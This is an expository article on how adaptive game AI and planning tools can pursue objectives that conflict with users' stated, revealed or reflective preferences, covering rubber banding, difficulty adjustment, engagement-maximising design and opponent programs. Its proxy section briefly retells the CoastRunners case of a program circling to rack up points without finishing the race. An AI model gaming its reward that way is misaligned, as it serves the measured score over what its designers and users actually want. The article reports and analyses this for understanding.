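# Conflicts between adaptive AI objectives and user preferences in games and interactive planning tools

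## What adaptive systems optimise and what their users want

An adaptive system observes a user and changes its later behaviour in response. Many video games do this. A racing game may slow its computer-controlled cars when the player falls behind, and an online game may pick tomorrow's opponents based on tonight's results. Many planners, which are programs that propose a route, schedule or other sequence of actions to reach a goal, also adapt to their users. The most familiar planner is the navigation app on a phone, but newer ones do much more than give directions. Singh (2026), in *Google Maps has an AI road trip planner*, describes a feature called Ask Maps that answers questions in plain language, draws up itineraries of several days and adjusts them along the way.

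Each of these systems has an objective, the quantity it is built to increase or reduce. The operator, the company or institution that runs the system, chooses that quantity in advance. It might be the minutes a trip takes, the share of attempts a player fails, or the hours people spend in the game. The choice often suits the user well enough. A program that minimises travel time works well for a driver who is late for an appointment, but it will still pick the fastest route on a Sunday when the same driver would rather take the coast road.

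### The adaptation loop

An adaptive system observes something about the user or the user's surroundings, estimates something it cannot observe directly, chooses the action that should best serve its objective given that estimate, and then observes again. Engineers call this a closed loop because the result of each action becomes input to the next. The pattern also appears outside games and maps. *A Review of Behavioral Closed-Loop Paradigm from Sensing to Intervention* (2025), which covers technology for changing how people eat, lists much the same stages: sensing, interpreting, intervening, and monitoring what the person does next.

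In racing games the crude form of the loop goes by the name of rubber banding. Rivals behind the player speed up and rivals ahead slow down, as if elastic joined the cars. Black Rock, the studio that made the off-road racing game *Pure*, rejected the crude form as unfair and built a subtler one, which Jimenez, one of its developers, has described in detail. Every rival in *Pure* has a set of skills, such as how well it performs tricks, and each skill is a number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Every rival also has a target point on the track, a certain number of metres ahead of the player or behind. The program computes each skill as

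$$s = s_0 + k \cdot d$$

where $s_0$ is the rival's initial skill, $d$ is how far the rival is short of its target point (negative if it has passed the point), and $k$ sets the strength of the effect. The adjustment stops growing beyond a maximum distance, 150 metres in Jimenez's illustration, and the result always stays between 0 and 1. If the player crashes and drops back, the target points drop back as well, and rivals now too far ahead of theirs lose skill and slow down.

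The program observes the cars' positions and estimates the player's ability almost entirely from the player's position. It then adjusts each rival's skill and checks the positions again a moment later. The designers set the objective in what they called a race script, in which a capable player was meant to start near the back, work up through the field and fight for first place in the last 20 to 30 per cent of the race. To get that effect, they made the rivals' target points move relative to the player during the race. The fastest group of rivals has a target 500 metres ahead of the player at the start, and the target gradually moves back until it is level with the player near the end.

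A route planner has the same parts in a less visible form. *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020) explains that Google predicts traffic later in a journey by combining live location data from people who are navigating with each road's historical traffic pattern. The program chooses a route using those predictions, along with road quality and directness. If it predicts a jam half an hour ahead, it moves the driver to another road. The driver's own behaviour also affects the route. *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers* (Samson and Sumi, 2019) recorded 65 trips by 17 drivers, found departures from the recommended route in 53 of the trips, and traced the new route that the app proposed after each departure. The program can recalculate from the driver's new position, but it cannot determine from that position why the driver turned off.

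### Objective, proxy and intent

A single planner can optimise for more than one objective. According to Google's help page on fuel-efficient routes, drivers get the fastest route when the setting is off. When it is on, the planner also considers fuel or energy use, and recommends the most efficient route if its arrival time is roughly the same as the fastest route's.

Drivers care about travel time directly, but often the objective is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its designers or users care about. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) retells a well-known example in which researchers trained a program to maximise its score in the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The program went in circles, scoring heavily without ever finishing the race. Engagement, which is measured use such as time played or return visits, is also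 a proxy when an operator reads it as enjoyment. *Beyond Asking* (2026) provides a less obvious case, a procedure that generates levels for a shooting game. A bot plays a draft level, and the program compares the difficulty the bot met with a target, then edits the enemies until the two differ by no more than 0.06 on the procedure's own scale. This brings the difficulty for the bot close to the target, but a human player may find the level harder or easier than the bot did.

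Intent is what the user is trying to achieve in a session or task. *Player-Centered AI for Automatic Game Personalization* (Zhu and Ontañón, 2020) borrows a scheme from the cognitive scientist Don Norman in which a person moves from a vague goal ("find a movie to watch") to a more specific intention and then to an action. Software can observe only the action, so it has to infer the goal and the intention. Users do not always have a finished intent to infer. *Say It or Grab It?* (2026), a study of people rearranging mixed-reality displays, treats clarifying and revising intent as the normal course of such work, in which users settle what they want by reacting to changes they can see. The same may hold for trip planning, though the study did not test that.

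### Stated, revealed and reflective preference

Suppose a player of an online game asks for hard matches, quits for the evening whenever they lose one, and half a year later is glad to have improved. The request is a stated preference, what a user says they want. The quitting points to a revealed preference, what an observer infers a user wants from their choices. The later gladness is evidence of a reflective preference, what the user would endorse after informed thought. Reflective preferences are nearly equivalent to Gabriel's "informed preferences", the ones a person would have if rational and informed, and to the "deep preferences" in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), those that would best satisfy the person's values and commitments.

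Users' statements are an imperfect guide to what they want because people find it hard to put their preferences into words. Ellis and Huang (2026) tested this in *Should I State or Should I Show?*. Their 267 subjects chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. One agent received the choices and another the instructions, and both predicted what the subject would pick in 13 new pairs. The agent with the choices was right 74 per cent of the time and the agent with the instructions 71 per cent; as few as two observed choices did as well as the written instructions. For about a quarter of subjects, however, the instructions produced better predictions. Subjects were no better than chance at picking the agent that predicted their own choices more accurately.

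However, Ellis and Huang scored both agents in that experiment against later choices, so revealed preference was both the standard and one of the approaches being tested. By that standard, a player's request for hard matches is a bad prediction if the player ends up quitting, but it may still be the better account of what the player cares about.

Choices are also imperfect evidence of what users want. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) reports a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that no amount of observation can determine both a person's preferences and how rational they are without some assumption about how people ought to reason. A player who quits a hard match might dislike hard matches, but could equally well like them and have a short temper. Choices also depend on what the system shows the user. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google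 Maps* (2023) set out to infer drivers' preferences from the roads they took. The fastest route matched the driven route exactly in 38.9 per cent of trips, while routes based on the inferred preferences did so in 49.6 per cent. However, the trips came from people using the app's active navigation, so drivers were presumably following the app's directions for some of the routes they took.

Reflective preference is the hardest to determine because it concerns what someone would endorse under conditions that may never arise. It may not even exist until somebody prompts the person to reflect. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that preferences in new situations form through reflection and rarely exist beforehand. Another reason to doubt the player's gladness as evidence is that it came after six months of hard matches. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive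 Alignment*, review research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. If the system had supplied six months of easy matches, the same player might now be glad to have had relaxing evenings.

### When an objective conflicts with a preference

A conflict is a case in which the system does better on its objective by giving the user an outcome they prefer less. In symbols, let $a$ and $b$ be two outcomes the system could bring about, and let $O$ be its objective, scored as the system itself scores it, mistaken estimates included. There is a conflict when

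$$O(a) > O(b) \quad \text{and yet the user prefers } b \text{ to } a.$$

A system's objective conflicts with a user's preference only if the system could produce both the outcome its objective favours and the one the user prefers. If every road into town is jammed, a route planner that sends a driver into a jam is not in conflict with the driver, even if the driver complains. A complaint therefore does not prove a conflict. Users may also keep using a system despite a conflict because they know of no better option.

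Whether an objective conflicts with what a user prefers can depend on which of the three kinds of preference is meant. The table compares two possible objectives with each kind, assuming that the player above plays longer when matches are easy and gains more skill when they are hard.

| Objective | Match the system picks | By stated preference (hard) | By revealed preference (easy) | By reflective preference (hard) |
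|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time played | Easy | Conflict | No conflict | Conflict |
| Skill gained | Hard | No conflict | Conflict | No conflict |

Commercial games have mostly been closer to the upper row. *AI-Enabled Serious Games* (2026) observes that systems that adjusted difficulty in the 1990s and 2000s targeted engagement, absorption and satisfaction rather than lasting competence.

More data about the player will not settle whether revealed, stated or reflective preference is the right standard. Gabriel argues that nobody can work out what a system ought to do just by studying what people do, since people can be mistaken. An operator that follows revealed preference can say that it never overrules what anyone does. Stated preference can be checked by the user, and *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* notes that a user may sincerely mean "do as I say, not as I do". Reflective preference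 comes closest to what people mean by their real wishes, but it is also the easiest to abuse, because an operator can claim to know what users would endorse without asking them. Anyone who alleges or denies a conflict has to say which standard they are using.

### Five causes

Conflicts that look alike from the player's chair or the driver's seat can come from quite different places.

1. The objective omits something the user cares about. In an example from Ellis and Huang, a traveller tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets an extremely long layover.
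2. The system misjudges the user. Zhu and Ontañón cite a player who got lost in one area of the horror game *Silent Hill: Shattered Memories*, which treated this as a decision to linger and served up more of the related content.
3. The operator wants something else. A company that sells extra lives makes a level harder at the point where players are likeliest to pay.
4. Users want incompatible things. Two strangers meet in one match, one hoping for an even contest and the other for an easy win after a bad day.
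5. One user's preferences disagree with each other. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips while hoping the host will put the bowl somewhere else.

An adaptive system can serve its users badly even when its operator has no competing interests. Kleinberg and colleagues built their mathematical model partly to show this: the platform in it cares only about its users' welfare, but still serves them badly because it infers their preferences from their behaviour. Operators may also have non-commercial aims that conflict with what users want. Zhu and Ontañón point out that the maker of an educational game may want every player to meet certain concepts, whatever the player would rather do. These causes can combine. A player who asks for hard matches but quits after losing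 has conflicting preferences, and a company that earns more from longer sessions has a reason to act on the quitting rather than the request.

### What adaptation adds

Software that never adapts can produce all of these conflicts, but users can learn its fixed rules and work around them. A player who notices that a rival always brakes early at the third corner can pass it there, and a driver who dislikes the toll bridge in a set of printed directions can cross that page out. An adaptive system responds to the workaround. When the player passes the rival, the rival's target point moves forward with the player, so the rival speeds up. When the driver leaves the suggested road, the system plans a new route that serves the same objective and may well lead back to the bridge.

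If the rule for adapting is itself fixed, users can learn it. Jimenez complained that under plain rubber banding the first three quarters of a race hardly counted, because the last stretch decided everything. A player who works this out can coast until the end. *Pure* blocked some of this by capping how far skills could shift. But a player who drives badly on purpose to get slower rivals also gives the system false evidence about their ability, so its next estimate reflects the tactic more than the player's skill.

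Users also change without any tactic. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes how AI chatbots and their users build up routines together and their exchanges narrow in range, so that both have changed between the tenth interaction and the five-hundredth. A player could develop a taste for a certain kind of match in the same way, and a conflict in the first week could fade because the player had got used to what was on offer. Few studies could detect this. Of the 50 works that *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviewed, 23 used one-off designs in which neither side adapted, 20 recorded adaptation in one direction, and only seven looked at people and systems adapting to each other.

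## Opponents that play to win

People buy chess programs to have an opponent, and many would object to one that let them win. But a chess program's objective is to win, and the person playing against it usually wants to win too, so by the definition given above, the two would seem to conflict in every game. Whether an opponent that tries to beat a player also works against the player's wishes depends on what people want from games.

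### Voluntary obstacles

The philosopher Bernard Suits gave the best-known account of game-playing in *The Grasshopper* (1978), which defines it in short as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". As Hurka explains in *How Much Are Games Like Art?* (2022), Suits's player pursues a goal that also makes sense outside the game, which Suits called the pre-lusory goal (from *ludus*, Latin for game). In basketball, this is to get a ball through a hoop. The lusory goal is to do so by the means the rules allow, which involves dribbling and getting past defenders. Someone who only cared about the ball going through the hoop could take a stepladder to an empty court, as Nguyen and Zagal point out in *Good Violence, Bad Violence* (2016). Players take on a goal for the sake of the means they must use to reach it, which reverses how people choose means and ends in everyday life.

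*Games and the Art of Agency* (Nguyen, 2019) distinguishes two motives for playing games. In achievement play, a person wants the win itself or something that comes with it, such as prize money. In striving play, a person takes up the aim of winning for the sake of the struggle. To show that striving play is possible, Nguyen imagines that a professional offers him free racquetball lessons, but not his wife, whom he plays against. If he wanted to win as often as possible, he should accept. Nguyen thinks he could reasonably refuse because the lessons would spoil their evenly matched games, even though he tries wholeheartedly to win each one. Similarly, Twister players have to try to stay upright, but the funniest part is when everybody falls over.

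Many people have both motives, like a poker player who enjoys the contest and also wants the money. In *Defending Games*, his reply to Hurka and other critics, Nguyen adds that Suits never tried to give a single account of what makes games valuable. So two people can both be playing chess in Suits's sense and want quite different opponents.

### When opposition serves the player

In *Competition as Cooperation*, Nguyen argues that players can help each other by trying to beat each other. The argument rests on four premises:

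1. A striving player values the struggle, and adopts the aim of winning in order to have it.
2. There is no struggle unless something resists the player's attempt to win.
3. In a contest, the opponent's own efforts to win supply that resistance.
4. The resistance is worth having only if it suits the player's skill and tastes.

If all four hold, an opponent that plays to win gives a striving player what they want from the game, so the apparent conflict in every chess game is misleading. A tennis player wants to win the point during a rally, but before the match would still choose an opponent who can return the ball. Showing that an opponent's objective conflicts with a striving player's preference therefore requires comparing whole matches, because a lost point, or even a lost match, is not enough to establish a conflict.

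Some experimental evidence supports the second and third premises. *Player Expectations of Strategy Game AI* (Gomme, 2023) analysed more than 200 forum comments and found that strategy players expect their opponents to provide tension, defined as the excitement of wanting an event to happen while somebody else's resistance makes it uncertain. In a custom scenario for the strategy game *Battle for Wesnoth*, players' reported tension was linked to their uncertainty and to how powerful they thought each side was. It was linked to how much they wanted the outcome only in a further experiment, which asked about "need" instead of investment.

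Opposition most often goes wrong at the fourth premise. Steven Weimer, another philosopher of sport, holds that consent is enough, so two people who agree to a boxing match each do the other a service by fighting it. Nguyen's counterexample is an expert martial artist who picks out cocky beginners, gets them to agree to a fight and humiliates them, knowing that they will not enjoy it. The beginners consented but got nothing they valued from the fight. Similarly, a player who selects the hardest setting has agreed to a hard match, but that is weak evidence that they want the match the program delivers.

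The first premise fails for an achievement player, and Nguyen accepts that opposition can then serve the player only in part. An Olympic finalist needs serious rivals, because a medal won against people who were not trying would be worth little, but a rival who wins still takes away something the finalist really wanted. Two human players must each give the other a worthwhile match, but a program doesn't need one, so its developers can fit its strength and style entirely to the person using it.

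### Unbeatable, generous and tedious opponents

An unbeatable opponent usually fails the fourth premise. Nguyen and Zagal observe that most people don't enjoy chess against somebody vastly better, and conclude that strong players who seek out novices to crush harm them. But a game can be impossible to win and still offer a good struggle. In *Space Invaders*, waves of enemies keep coming until the player loses, and success means lasting longer than before. Nguyen makes the same point about people who try to keep a tennis rally going as long as they can, knowing it must end. Chess has no comparable goal built in, though a player who wants to see how a perfect opponent would refute a favourite opening may welcome the strongest program available.

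An opponent that loses on purpose fails the third premise, because the player's moves meet no real resistance. It also disappoints achievement players, though only if they find out. Nguyen and Zagal give the example of a tournament player who would be upset to learn that their spouse had bribed the opponent to go easy. Gomme compares the experience to throwing basketballs blindfolded at an arcade machine, feeling pleased with one's score, and then discovering that the hoop has been moving to catch the ball. Hidden difficulty changes are open to the same objection, as are AI opponents that pass for people in online matches. An open handicap avoids it. If a strong chess player starts without a queen and then tries hard to win, the weaker player faces real resistance and knows what a victory is worth.

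The third awkward opponent wins by tedious tactics. A fighting-game character might land one punch and then run away until the clock stops. The player may dislike this even with an even chance of winning. The game designer David Sirlin, in his *Playing to Win Overview*, argues that people who are trying to win should use any tournament-legal move that helps. On that view, a complaint about running away is really a complaint about the rules. Nguyen and Zagal's ideal competitive game would satisfy both parties, because the strongest moves would also give the opponent the best challenge. Few games achieve this completely. A developer who programs an opponent to run away can't claim, as a human player can, to have wanted to win, and can change either the program or the rules.

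### "Good" AI and "fun" AI

Soren Johnson designed and programmed *Civilization IV*, part of a long-running series in which the player builds an empire in competition with several others, most of them usually controlled by the computer. In the description of the conference talk *Playing to Lose*, Johnson (2008) contrasted two views of a computer player. It can be the human player's opponent, which calls for "good" AI, or an extension of the game's design, which calls for "fun" AI. A later post about the talk places *Civilization* somewhere between the two.

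One example is cramming as many cities as possible onto the map, which is often a strong strategy but makes the game crowded and unpleasant. In the *Donkeyspace AI Interview*, Johnson explains that his team programmed the computer players not to push this strategy to an extreme. In a later game, *Old World*, the designers gave the map fixed city sites so that no player could overcrowd it.

Diplomacy caused Johnson more trouble. In a two-sided game, a program can judge a move by adding its own gain to the other side's loss, but with several sides it also has to decide whom to attack. Human players betray allies and gang up on whoever is about to win, and they mostly tolerate this from each other because they might have done the same. According to Johnson, players call a computer rival "crazy" when it behaves that way. His computer players therefore rarely attacked a human who was expanding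 quickly and leaving new cities undefended, although an experienced human opponent would have. Early rushes were also difficult to program, and he thought they would be a bad experience for the player.

Other developers take the idea further. In *AI and Designers Discussion*, an exchange Johnson published, Alex Hutchinson, a creative director at EA Montreal, describes arguing with engineers who wanted enemy soldiers to use cover intelligently and retreat when outflanked. Hutchinson wanted an outflanked soldier to look shocked and then let the player shoot him. Johnson replied that this may be right for a shooting game, where enemies have a different role from the player's, but that a strategy game in which everyone plays by similar rules has to stay challenging after the player has mastered it.

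These are experienced developers' judgements about what players enjoy, and neither man supports them with a survey or experiment. Still, the two developers identify a conflict that win rates wouldn't show. A soldier who always escapes and one who stands still might both lose half their fights, but Hutchinson's player would enjoy beating only one of them.

### Objectives other than winning

Developers have long weakened strong programs by limiting how far ahead they search or by adding random mistakes. The resulting play can be odd, with excellent moves and then a blunder no person would make. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, a 2020 paper by McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, introduced a chess program called Maia whose objective is instead to predict the move a person of a given rating would make. Maia does not search ahead. They trained nine versions, one for each band of player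 ratings from 1100 to 1900 on the website Lichess, using about 12 million human games per band. When tested on players in its own band, each version predicted their moves correctly about half the time, while the best conventional engine in the comparison reached about 46 per cent at most.

Maia is therefore an opponent of human strength that makes the sort of mistakes people make. The 2020 study measured only how well it predicts moves, which is a proxy for giving someone a good game. The developers note that Maia plays above the ratings of the players it learned from, because it chooses the typical move at a given level and so avoids individual players' stranger errors.

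Sony discouraged its racing program, Gran Turismo Sophy, from winning through unfair driving, but did not limit its skill. *Outracing Champion Gran Turismo Drivers with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the program, which was trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries many actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher numerical reward. Sophy earned reward for progress around the track and for overtaking, and lost it for leaving the road, hitting a wall or colliding with another car. It received additional penalties for running into the back of another car and for contact that the developers classed as unsporting. Without such penalties, a program that learns to win might well learn to push other cars off the road.

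Sophy raced against a team of four leading human drivers twice in 2021. It lost the first contest by 86 points to 70 and won the second by 104 to 52. Those results show that a program can win while its objective discourages dirty driving. For an ordinary player, an opponent that strong could be as discouraging as an unbeatable chess engine, even if it drives cleanly.

In 2026 Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, in *Minibal*, replaced the objective of winning with that of a balanced result. Their first version looks for

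$$\min_x \left| \min_y g(x,y) \right|$$

where $x$ is the program's strategy, $y$ is the opponent's, and $g$ is the final score from the program's side, positive for a win and negative for a loss. The inner minimum assumes that the opponent replies as well as possible. The outer one then chooses the strategy that brings the final score closest to zero. This turned out badly: the program lost 69 per cent of its matches and won about 1 per cent, perhaps because it was too willing to accept positions that were only slightly losing.

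The improved version, Minibal₊, aims for a score of zero or just above, and accepts a negative score only when nothing better is available. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave tested it on seven board games, including chess and the Chinese game xiangqi, with 800 matches per game at each search time. They gave Minibal₊ a strong method of evaluating positions and matched it against a program with a much weaker one. A standard search for the best move, using the same strong evaluations, won 95 per cent of its matches. With 20 seconds per move, Minibal₊ won 21 per cent, drew 54 per cent and lost 24 per cent. It needed no history of its opponent's games because it responds only to the position on the board. Against much weaker opponents, it was less successful at keeping results even and won considerably more than it lost.

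Cohen-Solal and Cazenave say that Minibal₊'s design prevents it from losing on purpose, because it ranks a narrow win above any loss. However, it will pass up a guaranteed win for a position that it rates as only slightly favourable, and it sometimes loses as a result. Making it take every guaranteed win prevents this but makes matches somewhat less balanced. Its pursuit of narrow wins might also bother a striving player. When the player blunders, Minibal₊ seeks the smallest advantage it can keep, so a serious mistake may do little harm. The player's decisions would then matter less than the even results suggest. Nobody has yet tested how this feels to people, because every opponent in the experiment was another program. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave expect people to find the closer matches more engaging, but they leave a study with human players for later.

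In *Mirror Mode in Fire Emblem*, Smid, van der Putten and Plaat (2025) asked people about a simplified version they had built of *Fire Emblem Heroes*, a game in which two teams of four fighters take turns to move and attack on a small grid. In the standard mode, enemies followed a fixed rule and attacked whenever a target was in range. In Mirror Mode, they learned from recordings of a person's earlier play. Their training combined imitating those recordings with rewards for defeating opponents and winning, so the objective was partly to resemble the player and partly to beat them.

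Twelve people with experience of strategy games played the standard mode first and Mirror Mode in a later session. In Mirror Mode, six faced enemies trained on their own play and six faced enemies trained on somebody else's. On a questionnaire with a maximum score of 45, average satisfaction rose from 34.8 for the standard mode to 38.0 for Mirror Mode. Eight people gave Mirror Mode the higher score, three preferred the standard mode and one rated them equally. The increase was not statistically significant in either group, and it made no detectable difference whose play the enemies were trained on.

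The players' comments are more informative than the totals. Players found the enemies more adaptable but less challenging, and several noticed how often they retreated. One wrote that the enemy "kept escaping rather than attacking", and another recognised their own strategy, carried out less cleverly. Yet one player found the defensive enemies much harder to attack effectively. The programs copied people's movements fairly well but seldom attacked. Everybody played Mirror Mode second, so growing familiarity with the game could also explain some of the higher scores. If the improvement is real, players preferred an enemy they found easier, which suggests that variety or surprise can matter to them as much as strength.

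### Players who want full-strength opposition

Some players reject opponents that hold back. *AI Fallibility And The Chick Parabola* (Johnson, 2010) retells the games journalist Tom Chick's well-known account of why. Chick came to like *Empire: Total War* as he learned how it worked, then lost interest once he had mastered it and saw how badly the computer played. He thought the game should have become more enjoyable at that point. The computer could not organise an effective invasion by sea, for instance, so a player who noticed this had little reason to defend the coast.

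A member of a *Civilization* fan forum made a related complaint in a thread titled *Soren Johnson's Blog*, objecting that the "fun" computer players in *Civilization IV* did not all try equally hard. Those that made little effort gave up land to an ambitious neighbour, which could grow into a superpower on the far side of the world before the human player had met it. By this argument, a half-hearted opponent is unfair as well as dull, because it helps a rival win. The critic wanted every computer player to try to win, in its own way.

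Others in the thread liked rivals with distinct characters and did not mind if some were weak. One said that an interesting, well-deserved loss was as good as a victory. This commenter is a striving player who favors "fun" AI, so enjoying struggle does not by itself imply wanting ruthless opponents.

Extra difficulty may not satisfy the critics either. Competent computer players are hard to build for strategy games, so developers often compensate by giving them free resources, better luck or knowledge of the whole map. Gomme reports that players resent these advantages as cheating and also resent the senseless moves they are meant to offset. On the forum, one player complained that on the hardest setting the computer could beat them to a valuable building even when they had every advantage in starting position and had planned for it from the first turn. Such players want an opponent that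 plays well, which the computer does not become by getting bigger advantages.

*Old World* has a mode, Competitive AI, for players who want rivals that will do almost anything to win. In this mode, other nations dislike the player simply for winning, attack an empire that expands too fast, and join forces against the leader near the end of the game. Johnson made it optional because he expected most players to resent a computer for behaviour they would accept from a friend.

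## Difficulty that adjusts to the player

*Old World*'s Competitive AI mode lets players choose the opposition they want. Many other games instead use dynamic difficulty adjustment, which automatically changes a game's difficulty in response to the player. For example, enemies may shoot less accurately after the player dies several times, or a puzzle may start from an easier position. These designs differ considerably in what they measure and even more in their purpose.

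### Challenge and flow

Challenge is the demand a game makes on a player's abilities. *Atari Games Challenge* (Jarma Montoya, Manca and colleagues, 2026) sorts challenge into four types. Performative challenge tests reflexes and accuracy, and cognitive challenge tests planning and memory. Decision-making challenge requires players to make complicated choices and adapt to the results, while emotional challenge requires resolve in response to a game's characters and story. A player with quick reflexes and a poor memory may therefore find one game easy and another of the same nominal difficulty very hard.

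The usual argument for adjusting challenge rests on flow, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for complete, enjoyable immersion in an activity. In the version that game designers use, flow occurs when challenge matches skill. Players become anxious when a game is much too hard for them and bored when it is much too easy. On a graph of challenge against skill, the region where the two match is a diagonal band called the flow channel. To keep players in the channel, a game has to get harder as they improve, and because people improve at different speeds, no fixed difficulty curve suits everybody.

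Flow theory leaves designers to decide how often a player in flow should fail. A player may also not want flow at a given time, and may prefer an easy game because it demands little. In *Rethinking dynamic difficulty adjustment for video game design*, Guo, Thawonmas and Ren reviewed the literature, reported that difficulty adjustment had mixed results for player experience, and criticised the field's "unhealthy reliance on Flow theory".

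### A simple controller

The plainest way to adjust difficulty is to pick a failure rate and steer towards it. After each batch of attempts, the game computes

$$d_{\text{new}} = d_{\text{old}} + k\,(f_{\text{target}} - f_{\text{observed}})$$

where $d$ is the difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1, $f$ is the share of attempts the player fails, and $k$ sets how strongly the game reacts.

Suppose the difficulty is 0.60, the designers want players to fail 40 per cent of attempts, and $k$ is 0.5. A player fails seven attempts out of ten. The gap is 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.30, half of that is −0.15, and the new difficulty is 0.45. If the player then fails half of the next batch, the difficulty drops again, to 0.40. The difficulty stops changing when the player's failure rate reaches the target.

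If $k$ is too large, the game overcorrects. With $k = 2$, the first batch would have taken the difficulty from 0.60 to zero. Small batches are also a problem, because luck has more effect on their failure rates. A player whose true failure rate is 40 per cent will still fail six or more attempts out of ten about one time in six, and with $k = 0.5$ the game would then get easier by at least 0.10 by chance alone.

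Teaching software used similar rules in the early decades of computer-assisted instruction. *AI-Enabled Serious Games* gives the example of a program that slows its presentation by 20 per cent when a learner's accuracy falls below 70 per cent. Such a program can adapt quickly without any model of why the learner is struggling.

The same is true of the controller. Suppose two players each fail seven out of ten attempts at difficulty 0.60. One wants to master the level as it stands and regards the failures as practice, while the other has had a long day and wants a rest. The controller lowers the difficulty to 0.45 for both. The first player loses the level they were practising, which is a conflict because the unwanted change brings the game closer to its target. The tired player does want an easier game, but 0.45 may not be easy enough, since the target is still four failures in every ten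 attempts.

Players can also exploit the rule by losing on purpose. Someone who normally fails four attempts in ten can deliberately fail three more, lowering the difficulty from 0.60 to 0.45, and then play the important attempt properly. The designers Andrew Rollings and Ernest Adams describe a game whose players similarly played badly in the levels before a difficult one. Like driving badly in *Pure*, this tactic misleads the system, but it also lets players get an easier game when they have no other way to ask for one. The player seeking mastery has no similar way to keep the difficulty at 0.60, because they would have to fail less often, which they cannot yet do.

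### Hamlet

*AI for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games* (Hunicke and Chapman, 2004) describes Hamlet, a system the two were building into the engine of the shooting game *Half-Life*. They wanted Hamlet to detect "flailing", when a player repeatedly runs short of what they need to get through a fight, and to step in before the player died again.

Hamlet records how much damage the player takes at each tick of the game's clock. It treats these amounts as independent random draws with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, so that the total after $t$ ticks follows roughly a normal distribution, with mean $t\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{t}$. For a player who now has health $z$, the probability of running out by then is

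$$P = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{z - t\mu}{\sigma\sqrt{t}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a player has 45 points of health and loses 3 points per tick on average, with a standard deviation of 6. The chance of running out is about 21 per cent after ten ticks and 71 per cent after twenty. Independence is a convenient assumption more than a realistic one, since a player under fire now will probably be under fire a moment later. Hunicke and Chapman themselves call the result a crude indicator.

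When the forecast is bad, the game can put a health pack in the scene, strengthen the player's ammunition or make the enemies less accurate. If the player keeps struggling, it can weaken enemies that have not yet appeared, or replace them with a type the player has handled better. Changes to enemies already in the fight take effect quickly but may make their behaviour look erratic. Players are less likely to notice changes made out of sight, though the effects are harder to predict. Hunicke and Chapman therefore planned to assign a penalty to each intervention, taking into account how often the player had died and how often the game had already helped.

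They also sketched two policies for the same system. Comfort Zone would keep the player at about half health, with occasional dips towards 25 per cent and rises towards 75. Discomfort Zone, intended for more experienced players, would make supplies scarce and enemies accurate, so that the player spends most of the time at 15 or 20 per cent. Having a separate target for each policy partly distinguishes the tired player from the one seeking mastery. But experience is a poor guide to which target a player wants, since experts can be tired too.

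Hunicke and Chapman had not yet run their planned evaluation with players. They intended to use heart-rate monitors and to count Hamlet a success if it kept players alive longer and kept their arousal steady. A player who was annoyed throughout could have met that standard.

### The AI Director

In Valve's *Left 4 Dead* (2008), a team of four survivors moves through places overrun by zombies. A set of programs called the AI Director controls how many zombies appear and when. Booth's *The AI Systems of Left 4 Dead* explains that Valve had noticed a natural rhythm in its earlier game *Counter-Strike*, in which quiet tension gave way to bursts of fighting. Constant combat tired players and long lulls bored them, so Valve designed the Director to alternate between intense and quiet periods.

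Valve's Left 4 Dead estimates each survivor's "emotional intensity" from events in the game. Intensity rises when zombies injure the survivor, in proportion to the damage, and when the survivor is incapacitated or dragged off a ledge. It also rises when a zombie dies nearby, and closer deaths raise it more. Intensity falls over time, except while zombies are attacking.

The Director then runs a cycle based on the highest of the four intensities. It sends zombies at full strength until that intensity crosses a threshold, and keeps them coming for another three to five seconds. It then stops sending new crowds and waits for the current fight to die down. The team gets 30 to 45 seconds of relative quiet, or less if it has moved far enough ahead, before the cycle restarts. Boss monsters appear regardless of the cycle.

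Booth says the Director adjusts pacing, not difficulty, because it changes how often the peaks come but not how high they are. *AI-Enabled Serious Games* still counts it as difficulty adjustment, with some justification, since a battered team is more likely to survive if it gets a rest.

The Director has no information about whether anyone enjoys this rhythm. *Procedural Game Adaptation*, Thue and Bulitko's mathematical account of games that change as people play, describes the designers' goal as maximising a reward that the player experiences but the program cannot observe. It shows that the Director never explicitly estimates this reward, but that its cycle implies an estimate. For every player, new zombies count as good while intensity is low and as bad once it has peaked. By contrast, Thue and Bulitko's own storytelling system, PaSSAGE, keeps a separate score for each of five styles of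 play, so a player who attacks a wolf instead of talking to it is more likely to meet giant spiders later.

The Director bases its pacing on the highest intensity in the team, so one overwhelmed survivor brings a lull for all four, even if a teammate was hoping for a longer fight. Some rule like this is unavoidable when four people share one stream of zombies, and protecting the person in most trouble is a defensible choice.

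### Maximising the number of rounds

Hamlet and the Director adjust difficulty according to their designers' ideas of a good experience. The publisher Electronic Arts instead adjusted difficulty to maximise engagement. In *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2017) argued that earlier systems relieved players' immediate boredom or frustration but did not account for what would keep them playing in the long run. The researchers aimed to maximise the total number of rounds a person plays over the whole game.

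They tested the idea on a mobile puzzle game with more than 200 levels, in which players swap coloured items to line up three or more. The model describes a player's position by two numbers, the level $l$ and the attempt $t$ at that level. After each round, the player either wins and moves up, loses and tries again, or churns, which here means not playing for seven days. If $w$ is the chance of winning, $c_W$ the chance of churning after a win and $c_L$ the chance of churning after a loss, the expected number of rounds from that position onwards is

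$$R_{l,t} = 1 + w(1-c_W)R_{l+1,1} + (1-w)(1-c_L)R_{l,t+1}$$

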